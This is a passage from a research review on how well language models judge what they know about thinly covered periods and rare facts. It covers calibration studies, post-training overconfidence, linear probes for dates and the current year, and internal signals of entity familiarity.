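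The same error may occur for the last few months before a cutoff, even when no two people share a name. Suppose a town elected a new mayor three weeks before the training text ended, and 40 documents name the new mayor while 4,000 name the old one. Both sets of documents use "the mayor of" and the town's name, so only the date separates the two facts. If the model doesn't take the date into account, it will name the old mayor with 99% confidence, because the years just before the election are better covered.

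Zhang and colleagues measured which answers models gave, not how confident they were, so applying their findings to confidence is an inference. Ni and colleagues' results support that inference for films and songs but provide little evidence about namesakes, because the researchers discarded film and song questions involving very common names. A correction that counted documents by name would also fail for namesakes, since "Frederick II" and "Jerusalem" appear together so often.

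Models confuse people who share a name in ordinary use. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people or other subjects on Wikipedia, and used such names to elicit biographies that combine true facts about different people. Models can also confuse two famous people. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists ten questions about scientists that all eight model settings got wrong. In one, the answer was Jennifer Doudna and the alternative was Frances Arnold, both winners of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

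### Local news in Marathi

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on facts that may be rare in training text despite dating from well-covered years. Three native speakers of Marathi, a language of western India, wrote 201 questions about regional news from before the models' cutoffs. One is about a 2022 tribunal order to stop tree felling in part of the city of Nashik.

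Kale used 750 general trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles, each in English and in Marathi translation. The models stated their confidence before attempting each question and again after seeing their own answer. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for the trivia questions.

| Model | Questions | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia in English | 0.195 | 0.194 |
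| GPT-5.4 | Trivia in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.189 |
| GPT-5.4 | Local news in Marathi | 0.421 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia in English | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia in Marathi | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Local news in Marathi | 0.378 | 0.255 |

Translation made little difference to GPT-5.4's calibration and a modest difference to Sonnet 4.6's. Changes on mathematics and logic were also small, at most 0.04. Both models were much worse calibrated on local news.

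Confidence also did a poor job of separating right from wrong answers on the local questions. When the models stated their confidence before answering, AUROC was 0.521 for GPT-5.4 and 0.558 for Sonnet 4.6. With 201 questions the standard error is at least 0.04, so neither figure is clearly better than chance. When they stated it after answering, AUROC rose to 0.579 and 0.616. Writing an answer evidently gives a model some information about whether it knows the fact.

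The result suggests that a model can't rely on the year alone to judge how much it knows about a period. Plenty of text covers 2022, yet both models judged poorly what they knew about that year in one region. But Kale warns that the two sets of questions differ in more than locality. For example, people graded the local answers and could give partial credit, while the trivia answers had to match a reference. Kale doesn't report average confidence and accuracy on the local questions, and the ECE alone can't confirm that the models were overconfident, though that is more likely than underconfidence.

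In Kale's analysis of 200 wrong answers from across the tests, models were most confident when they had made facts up, at 84% before answering and 76% after. This result partly follows from how the categories were defined, because annotators used one only for facts a model had fabricated "confidently" and another for answers that hedged between alternatives.

### What post-training does to confidence

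All the models in these tests had been through post-training, which may cause much of their overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base (pretrained only) and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 points on average, but they also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.062 to 0.220. Most of the increase in ECE remained when the researchers removed the chat format.

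They also found that the models overrate their own answers. They showed a model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as something the user had written, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 8 to 22 points. Confidence in some wrong answers was close to zero when they were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. If this bias raises low confidence the most, it would shrink the difference in confidence between thinly covered and well-covered periods.

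Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether base models handle rare facts better, in *The Alignment Paradox*. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and counted errors made with at least 95% confidence. Each base model made between 38 and 104 such errors, and each post-trained model made between 560 and 2,061. Among questions with page-view data, these errors were concentrated on less popular subjects, with 10 to 10,000 views a month. The base models gave low probabilities to their answers about unfamiliar subjects.

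The exact multiples are doubtful because the two versions received different prompts. In the three pairs tested with simpler prompts for the post-trained models, the increase fell from 10–26 times to 4–14 times, excluding a figure for Llama 3 8B that fell from 35 times to 6. The paper's tables also conflict on accuracy, which post-training lowers by about ten points in one table and raises by about as much in another. But an increase is consistent with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results.

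Huang and colleagues also followed the model Tülu 3 through its training. Near-certain errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferred answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check. Near-certain correct answers rose too, from 6.5% to 24.6% of the questions. About 4% of the base model's near-certain answers were therefore wrong, within the 5% that 95% confidence allows, compared with 13% of the finished model's.

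After post-training, a model's confidence can still help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In Ni and colleagues' test, token probabilities from post-trained models still had an AUROC of 0.84. A model can therefore be far too confident everywhere and still be somewhat less confident about the answers it gets wrong.

### Would a base model know its thin periods?

A base model might do better. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, whatever the wording. This held when they answered immediately but not when they reasoned first. If a base model's probabilities spread over many candidate answers for a rare fact, they should also do so for a rare fact from a period with little coverage in the training data.

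A model can be well calibrated on average and still be poorly calibrated on a period with little training text. If a period supplies 0.1% of the text, a 30-point error in confidence there moves the overall average by 0.03 points, so pretraining does little to correct it. Pretraining also wouldn't remove confusion with a better-covered subject, because Zhang and colleagues produced that confusion without any post-training.

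No published study appears to have compared the calibration of base and post-trained models period by period. The closest is *Chronologic* (2026), which tests models on questions about the past. When it scored the probabilities that models gave to candidate answers, the best Brier scores came from the base version of Talkie 1930, a model pretrained on nineteenth- and twentieth-century text. The post-trained version did worse. But many of the answers are long enough for style to affect their probability. Modern models sometimes did worse than chance because they gave modern phrasing a higher probability than authentic phrasing. A test of base models by period would need short answers, such as names and dates, to avoid this.

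### From rare facts to thin periods

These results apply to a period only if the facts in question are themselves rare in the training text, and the total amount of text about the period doesn't show whether they are. Popularity today can also be a poor measure of how often a fact appears in training. A mayor elected just before the cutoff may get thousands of page views the following month but barely appear in the training text.

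Applying the studies of rare facts to whole periods also assumes that post-training treats rare facts alike whatever their date, which it probably doesn't. GPT-4o's refusals suggest that developers teach some models to be careful about recent events, but no similar training is known for the eleventh century. This training could make models look better on the months around their cutoff than the studies of rare facts would predict.

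Tests on rare facts also need questions with known answers. Every film in Ni and colleagues' data has a director, so a model that names the wrong one has missed a fact it could have learned. These tests can't show whether a model would recognise a question that can't be answered from any surviving source, such as who ruled Alodia in 1050.

Researchers could test this directly on a model with public training data. They could choose questions of the same kind whose answers each appear in about 50 documents. Half the questions would be about the 1990s and half about a thin period, one with little training text. If accuracy and confidence were the same for both halves, the findings on rare facts would apply unchanged to thin periods. If accuracy were the same but confidence were lower for the thin period, the model would be lowering its confidence because of the date itself. If accuracy were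 lower but confidence the same, the problem would be worse for thin periods than the studies of rare facts suggest, perhaps because the model has learned too little about the surrounding events to detect that an answer doesn't fit.

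## What models encode about dates and the present

A model can lower its confidence because of a question's date only if the date affects its internal calculations. Researchers look for such effects in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The activations contain a good deal of information about when things happened and what year it is, but that doesn't mean they also contain information about how much the model knows about a period.

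### Reading dates with a linear probe

A probe is a small model that reads a property from these activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes to read dates from the names of people and works and from news headlines. They used the pretrained Llama 2 models. For people, the procedure was:

1. Run a name such as "Cleopatra" through the model and save the activations $a_i$ at its last token in one layer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
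2. Repeat this for thousands of people with a known year of death $t_i$, and set some of them aside for testing.
3. Use the others to find a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum comes close to the year of death.
4. Use the same weights to predict the year of death $\hat t_i$ of the people set aside.

The weights $w$ and a constant $b$ come from ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_i (t_i - w \cdot a_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

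The term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the names it trains on. The score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \hat t_i)^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

where $\bar t$ is the average year of death in the test set. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. Worse guesses score below 0.

| What the probe predicts | Items | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
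|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of death of historical figures, 1000 BCE to 2000 CE | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books, 1950–2020 | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Publication date of New York Times headlines, 2010–2020 | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

More flexible probes did hardly any better, so a weighted sum captures most of the information about dates. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole century out of the probe's training set, the probe on the 70B model still placed people from that century in time almost as accurately as before.

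"Language Models Represent Space and Time" notes that a probe can find information the model never uses. It also reports some evidence that the 7B model does use its information about dates. Fixing a single neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book.

### Word vectors also predict dates

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test on historical figures without a language model. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the result. With GloVe, a common set of vectors, the probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.50, compared with 0.78 for his own probe on Llama 2 7B.

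Word vectors can do this because texts about people from the same era share a vocabulary. A name like Æthelred mostly appears near words about Anglo-Saxon England, which is enough for a rough date.

A rough date also earns a high score. Suppose someone knew only whether each person died before 500 CE, between 500 and 1400, or after 1400, and guessed the average year for that era. The $R^2$ would be 0.80, slightly above Llama 2 7B's. Knowing the century would give almost 1. If deaths are spread evenly over a century, their standard deviation is about 29 years, while for the whole dataset it is roughly 450 years:

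$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{29^2}{450^2} \approx 0.996$$

Among people who died in the same century, the probes' predicted death years were barely correlated with the true ones (0.05 for GloVe and 0.12 for Llama 2 7B). The median error was 95 years for Llama 2 7B and 175 for GloVe, because the Llama probe placed more people in the right century.

Some of that advantage comes from identifying which person a name refers to. An average of word vectors can't separate one Frederick II from another. When Barenholtz instead used a vector for each person's Wikipedia article, the $R^2$ rose to 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama 2 7B on the same people. This comparison favours the article vectors, because each one is already matched to the right person.

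He also left out longer periods than Gurnee and Tegmark did, dividing the figures into five blocks of equal size and training each probe on four of them. Llama 2 7B's $R^2$ fell to 0.19 and GloVe's to −0.11. For the earliest block, people who died before about 1150, Llama 2 7B's median error was 509 years. A probe can estimate dates in a gap between the centuries it trained on, but it does badly on dates outside that range. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports the same result for dated texts and describes the learned representation of time as a local ordering rather than a universal axis. A probe trained on older events may therefore misdate events from the last months before a cutoff.

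Barenholtz's results show that a probe can read a date from a name even when the model has little or no knowledge of what the name refers to. Such a probe would give a year of death even for Prince Frederick II of Varnia, the invented ruler from the earlier example. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack a timeline. He tested no model larger than Llama 2 7B, and word vectors can't explain why changing one neuron changes a predicted decade.

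### The year implied by verb tense

Besides the dates of events, a model may encode what year it is now. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this in two ways.

One uses grammar. They gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and looked at the probabilities of the next word. If "was" and "were" are more likely than "is", "are" and "will", the model treats 1960 as past. They repeated this for every year from 1950 to 2050. The associative current year is the first year for which the past tense becomes less likely than the present and future together:

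$$y^* = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

This tense-based year is the estimate mentioned earlier, which was about ten months from the end of the training data on average. It matched the final year of the training data in four of the 13 base models, was one or two years too early in eight, and was a year too late in OLMo 2 7B. A version with a month in the prompt had an average error of nine months. Over half of that error came from OLMo 2 7B, whose estimate for the present was January 2029.

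It might seem that this year marks where the training text becomes thin, but it depends on proportions rather than amounts. Let $m(t,w)$ again be the amount of text about period $t$ that people write in period $w$, now including what they write in advance. Text written after year $t$ mostly describes it in the past tense, and text written before or during it often uses the present or future. The tense should therefore switch at roughly the first year for which

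$$\sum_{w>t} m(t,w) < \sum_{w \le t} m(t,w)$$

If the corpus had only a tenth as much text about every year, the counts for each tense would shrink by the same factor, and the year at which the model switches tense would stay the same. Measurements fit the idea that the switch depends on the relative frequency of the tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in OLMo 2's training data. The switch year implied by these counts moved from 2020 in the first stage of pretraining to 2024 in the second. The switch year in the model's own use of tense moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1B model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7B model.

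One of their checks comes closer to measuring amounts of data. They put the year last, in sentences such as "The party was fun in 2015" and "The party is fun in 2015", and computed the probability of the whole sentence. In all six models tested, both versions became more probable as the year approached the cutoff, then dropped sharply. This may partly reflect how often each year appears in such sentences, but they didn't compare the probabilities with those counts. Steps of a year are also too coarse to show sparse data in the last few months before the cutoff.

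### The year a model states

The other measurement, the declarative current year, is the average year a model gives in response to ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is" for base models. The table shows OLMo 2 1B at successive stages of training. Van Adrichem and colleagues did the post-training for the last two rows themselves.

| Stage of training | Stated year | Standard deviation across prompts | Probability of the stated year |
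|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 2015 | 2.3 years | 4% |
| Second stage of pretraining | 2011 | 15.0 years | 6% |
| Post-training on example answers | 2023 | 0 | 48% |
| The same, without examples that contain years | 2021 | 0 | 19% |

The base model had no consistent answer for the current year, although it used tenses as if the present were 2023. Post-training on example answers made its answer consistent, even when the examples contained no years. When the examples did contain years, those years determined the model's answer. Adding 200 to each of them made the model answer 2223.

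The base model's low probabilities are reasonable, since a web page could come from almost any recent year. After post-training, the model gives one year with much more confidence, and in ordinary use that year is soon out of date.

### Different parts of the network

The two years could still come from one internal representation. To test this, van Adrichem and colleagues changed OLMo 2 7B's activations and watched what happened to its output.

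For the tense-based year, they used pairs of prompts such as "In 1850, there" and "In 2400, there". They trained a method to find a single direction in the activations at the last token of the year, then replaced only the first prompt's value along that direction with the second's. If the direction carries the information that sets the tense, the model should switch from "was" to "will". They found such a direction in layers 4 to 22. With a random direction, the output matched the prediction only 14% of the time, which is the share of pairs where the tense shouldn't change.

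In the early layers, the direction responds to anything that looks like a year. Values taken from sums such as "4 - 3 + 1741 is" also set the tense, with over 90% success in several layers. The direction's response starts to depend only in later layers on whether the number is used as a date.

For the stated year, they zeroed the output of parts of the network at one token at a time and measured how the prediction changed. The places where this had the largest effect varied with the wording of the question. The effect was often largest at the first token of the prompt, even when that token had nothing to do with time. For tense, zeroing parts of the network had the largest effect at the year itself in early layers and at the final token in later ones. The stated year has no such consistent location, so the two probably depend on different processes.

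### Changing one year without the other

Telling a model the date may change its answers about the date but little else. Van Adrichem and colleagues put "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 and counted exact matches.

| Model | Stated year matches | Tense-based year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, post-trained with a year in the system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
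| OLMo 2 1B, post-trained without one | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The tense-based year of the two OLMo 2 1B models stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the prompt. Qwen3.5 27B did far better, so the separation varies in strength between models. Most of the 351 targets are also unrealistic, because a developer would usually need to move the date by a year or two, and only a few targets test that.

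Other methods had similar problems. Post-training on examples with shifted years brought the stated year within a year of all eight targets, but the tense-based year matched only one of them. Editing the weights that link years to tenses brought the tense-based year within six years of all eight targets but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year made it match every target but left the tense-based year between 2020 and 2023.

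These results complicate the earlier proposal to change the date in the prompt and see whether refusals change with it. Refusals should change if they depend on the stated year, but if they depend on a sense of the present learned in pretraining, they may not, and a researcher could mistake a rule about dates for real awareness of missing knowledge. Comparing questions from the same period avoids this problem.

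### The most recent Olympics

A model that places the present in 2023 should name Beijing as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. An answer of PyeongChang implies that the model places the present between 2018 and 2021. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested 18 such recurring facts, including Nobel prizes, heads of government and World Cup hosts, with three wordings of each.

Base versions of OLMo 2 1B and 7B gave an answer that was current in 2023 for 4% of the prompts, a real but older answer for 81%, and a made-up answer for 15%. They never declined to answer. After post-training on example answers, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and made up answers to 5%. The share of current answers rose to 25%.

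The base models may have learned the newer answers even though they gave old ones. A sentence that begins "The most recent Winter Olympics was held in" could come from a page written in 2011 or 2019, and a base model continues it without being given the date. Because old pages outnumber new ones, the model may favour the older answer. Whether or not the models had learned the newer answers, the year implied by their use of tense was close to right while their facts about the present were years old, so encoding the current year evidently didn't lead them to favour current facts.

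The refusals may mean that post-training taught the models to recognise out-of-date knowledge, or the models could equally have learned to decline any question phrased with "most recent". The paper doesn't test whether the models refused the questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

In another test, the models had to work out the date from an event named in the prompt, such as "During the Edward Snowden NSA surveillance revelations, there". The events ranged from 2010 to 2028. The past tense dominated throughout, even for events after the cutoff. Some prompts are ambiguous, since "the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles" could mean 1984 as well as 2028. But the pattern held across 29 prompts, so the models seem to switch tense clearly only when the prompt states a year.

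### Distances between years

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. For pairs the same number of years apart, larger models tended to rate years far from the present as more alike than recent years.

To describe this, they measured each year's distance from a reference year $R$ on a logarithmic scale. For two years $i$ and $j$ on the same side of $R$, the predicted difference is

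$$d(i,j) = \bigl|\ln|R-i| - \ln|R-j|\bigr|$$

With $R = 2025$, the difference between 1525 and 1625 is $\ln(500/400) \approx 0.22$, and the difference between 1915 and 2015 is $\ln(110/10) \approx 2.40$. Both gaps are a hundred years, but the recent one is almost eleven times as large on this logarithmic scale. People judge the strength of many physical stimuli in a similar way.

The formula fits only moderately well. Two small models gave ratings that no formula predicted. For six of the other ten, including GPT-4o ($R^2 = 0.54$) and Llama 3.1 70B (0.58), this formula predicted the ratings best. For the remaining four, the size of the numbers or the digits they share predicted the ratings slightly better. Li and colleagues also fixed the reference year at 2025 instead of fitting it. The years they found each model distinguished most sharply were 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0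 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5 14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o.

If thin training text makes years look alike, this compression could be a sign of temporal density. Models rated future years as especially similar, and so did three embedding models, which turn text into vectors. Li and colleagues think the likely reason is that the training text describes few distinct events in those years. They didn't count any text to check this, and they apply the explanation only to the future, not to poorly documented parts of the past.

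The estimated reference years are weak evidence that models distinguish years best where they have the most text. Three of them are close to 2008 and 2010, the years that OLMo 2's training text mentions most. But they were estimated for models other than OLMo 2, and the digits could also explain the pattern, since 2009 and 2010 differ in two digits and 2010 and 2011 in only one. A better test would use years where the amount of coverage doesn't follow distance from the present. If the amount of text matters, models should distinguish 1943 from 1944 more sharply than the formula predicts, because so many people have written about the Second World War.

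### Attention heads for time-specific facts

A model also has to use the date in a question to pick the right fact. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between tokens. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, studied three small models and found one or two heads in each that matter for questions such as who was president of South Korea in 2004, but not for questions about facts that never change.

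Switching off these heads lowered the average probability of the correct answer to dated questions by 4 points in Llama 2 7B, 3 in Qwen1.5 7B and 9 in Phi-3 Mini. For questions about unchanging facts, the probability changed by less than a point. With the heads off, Llama 2 7B often gave the answer for another year, and the effect was larger for some years than for others.

These heads seem to help a model select a fact by date, so they may help it tell the new mayor from the old one when only the date distinguishes them. But nothing suggests that they signal when the model has no fact for a date. Park and colleagues concentrated on the years 1999 to 2009, well before the models' cutoffs, and didn't measure how much text covered each year.

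### Encoding a date is not encoding how much one knows

A model could place an event in June 2026, treat that month as the present, and still answer questions about it as confidently as questions about 1998. To detect that it learned little about June 2026, the model would need some internal signal of how much it learned about the period, and the studies of dates don't test for one.

Such a signal is plausible, because a model's activations partly reflect how often terms appeared in its training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For some kinds, a single linear formula turns the model's representation of almost any subject (the musician) into its representation of the right answer (the instrument). The formula tended to work better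 when the training text mentioned the subject and answer together more often ($r = 0.82$). From measurements like these, Merullo and colleagues could estimate roughly how often a term appeared in training, even for a model they hadn't used to fit the estimate.

They estimated frequencies for terms, though, not periods. They also made these estimates from outside the model, which may not have access to the same information when it answers. Signals that a subject appeared in its training data would be more directly useful to the model.

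A probe for periods could use the same method as the probes for dates, with a different target. Researchers would take a model with public training data and ask it who held various offices in various years. For each question, they would count the number $n$ of training documents that cover that place and time, then train a probe on the activations at the end of the question to predict $\log_{10} n$.

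The obvious problem is that the probe could cheat by reading the date. If it can tell that a question is about 1954, it can learn how much text there usually is about the 1950s, even if the model encodes nothing of the kind. Including places with very different coverage in each decade would help, but the probe could then learn which place names are common. A stronger test would compare two models:

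1. Train two small models on the same corpus, but remove nine-tenths of the documents about the 1950s for one of them.
2. Ask both models the same questions about every decade.
3. For each model, train a probe on all decades except the 1950s.
4. Apply each probe to the questions about the 1950s.

A probe that reads only dates and place names would estimate the value for the 1950s from the surrounding decades and predict about the same amount of text for both models. A probe that reads how much the model learned should give a value about 1 lower for the model with the reduced text, because dividing $n$ by ten lowers $\log_{10} n$ by 1. Researchers could repeat the test with the model's accuracy as the target, which is closer to self-knowledge.

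A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the signal it detects. To test whether the model uses it, researchers could shift the activations along the probe's direction while the model answers, and measure its stated confidence and how often it refuses. If a shift towards "little text" made the model more hesitant about a question it normally answers firmly, the signal would be affecting its confidence. If nothing changed, the model would have unused information about which periods it saw little text about, and developers could try to train it to use that information.

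## Internal signals of familiarity with a subject

Researchers have found signals in models' activations that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. If a model saw little text about the people and places of a period, their names should register as unfamiliar, and this could indirectly indicate that the model knows little about the period.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders. A single number in a model's activations usually helps to represent many unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret alone. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the whole list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a much larger dictionary:

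$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and $a_j$ is the strength of direction $j$, which is zero for almost all directions at any one token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using more directions. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a latent and work out what it represents from the text that activates it.

The team asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They compared how often each latent was active at the last token of known and unknown names. The best latents were in the middle layers and distinguished known from unknown names for all four types. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented names "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

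The team tested whether these latents affect behaviour by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations while the model answered, a method called steering. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also a question about a well-known player. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised refusals about known entities too. Steering with the known-entity latent made Gemma invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss, but overall this latent lowered Gemma's refusals only slightly and Llama's not at all.

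The autoencoders learned their latents from pretrained models, yet the latents affected refusals in the post-trained versions. This suggests that a model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones after pretraining, and that post-training teaches it to refuse when a name is unfamiliar. A model's answers about its own knowledge can still be wrong. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

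### Does the model use the signal?

Steering can push a latent far beyond any value it takes in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether this explains the effect on refusals. They confirmed that the two latents separate known from unknown entities, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the known-entity latent and 0.75 for the unknown-entity latent. They also confirmed that strong steering increases refusals, from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. But setting the unknown-entity latent to a high value within its normal range changed refusals by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

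They also copied the unknown-entity latent's value from unknown names to known ones in matched questions. Gemma refused questions about unknown entities 28 percentage points more often than questions about known ones, and the copying reproduced about 3 points (12%) of that difference. This result could also be due to chance.

Another test compared common and less common names for the same thing. Models answered questions more accurately when a video game was called *Battlefield Play4Free* than when it was called "BFP4F", and across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11 points higher with the common name. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name recovered almost all of this gain, while copying only the known-entity latent recovered none. The activations at a name therefore carry information that the model uses, but this latent accounts for little of it.

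Che and Li got better results with a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying values along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals. Removing the signal at the same place hardly reduced refusals, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, by contrast, copying reproduced 27% and removal eliminated 61%. So familiarity probably influences refusals, through a more spread-out mechanism than the original steering results implied.

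A signal that reliably detects unfamiliar subjects can still be a poor way to control the model's behavior. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* that a probe on Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated questions about real and invented entities, but that steering along one such direction made the model fabricate more. The direction they used to detect invented entities was almost perpendicular to the one that promotes refusals (a cosine of 0.12, where 1 means the same direction). They warn that this angle can't predict whether steering will work, so the steering result is the stronger evidence. The detection score may also overstate how well the model recognizes unfamiliar entities, because many of the invented names, such as "Norlandia", sound made up.

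Some models have an internal signal of familiarity but almost never act on it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. Simple measures of their activations separated the famous names from the obscure real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Yet in 2,520 answers about mostly obscure or invented athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once. Familiarity with a name also didn't guarantee accurate answers. The largest model gave fully correct answers about only 19 of 42 famous athletes under a strict grader, and 33 under a more lenient one.

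False recognition persists in recent models. According to *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of invented names. This result concerns the models' answers, so their activations may still separate the invented names from real ones.

### Degrees of familiarity

To identify a period the model knows little about, a signal must separate real names from invented ones and also be weaker for real subjects with little training text. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested this on twelve models with 1,200 real Polish people and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. A probe learned to tell the most-viewed real names from the invented names, using the models' activations at the end of a question such as "Who is X?".

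In models built for Polish or trained further on Polish text, the probe's score rose with page views (average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). In the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, the correlation was at most 0.11. The probe separated real from invented names in those models, but little-known writers scored almost as high as famous ones.

The PLLuM models' developers made them by training Mistral NeMo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B further on Polish text. This extra training seems to be why the correlation rose, from 0.10 to 0.28 for Mistral NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 for Llama. By analogy, a model that had read little about medieval Nubia might recognise that a Nubian name was real without its activations showing how little it knew about the person.

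The score also helped predict errors in the two models for which Brzezinka reports the test, Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B, even after controlling for page views and type of subject. It therefore held some information about the model's knowledge beyond the subject's popularity. In Gemma 4 12B, steering along a familiarity direction raised refusals from 24% to 100% for well-known names and lowered them from 73% to zero for unknown ones. But Che and Li's audit shows that an effect of steering doesn't establish that the model normally relies on the direction.

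### Errors that look like recall

A model can recognise a subject and still get a fact about it wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) divides false answers by whether the model drew on what it had learned about the subject. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is probably using a real association, since he lived and worked there for years. The paper calls this an associated hallucination. A model that gives Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston may have no information about her and just be naming a plausible city, which the paper calls an unassociated hallucination.

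They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 sentences to complete, built from facts in Wikidata. To classify each wrong answer, they ran the model again with attention to the subject's name blocked, so that later tokens could not draw on it. They then compared the probabilities of the possible next tokens before ($P$) and after ($Q$) the block, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

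The divergence is zero if blocking the name changes nothing, and it grows as the answer depends more on the name. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. Many correct answers must fall below that average, so the model probably drew on the subject for some of the errors in the unassociated group too.

For Llama, the mix depended strongly on how popular the subject was, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

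| Type of answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

Associated hallucinations made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular.

Wrong answers about a familiar subject resemble correct recall because the model produces both in the same way. Early layers gather information about the subject at its name, attention in the middle layers carries that information to the end of the sentence, and the upper layers turn it into an answer. When the question is where Obama was born, the model goes through these steps whether it answers Honolulu or Chicago, since the process can retrieve an association other than the one the question asked about.

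The measurements fit this account. In Llama's middle layers, the activations at the subject's name were about as large for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and roughly 5% smaller for unassociated ones. Much less information about the subject then reached the end of the sentence in unassociated cases. The activations there stayed similar across unassociated cases (a cosine similarity of about 0.5 at layer 25) but diverged for correct answers and associated hallucinations (about 0.2). Cheang and colleagues defined the groups partly by blocking attention, so the difference in attention partly follows from that definition. But disrupting the activations at the name or at the end of the sentence gave the same pattern.

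As a result, the usual methods of detecting errors work well for only one of the groups. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of hallucination from correct answers.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
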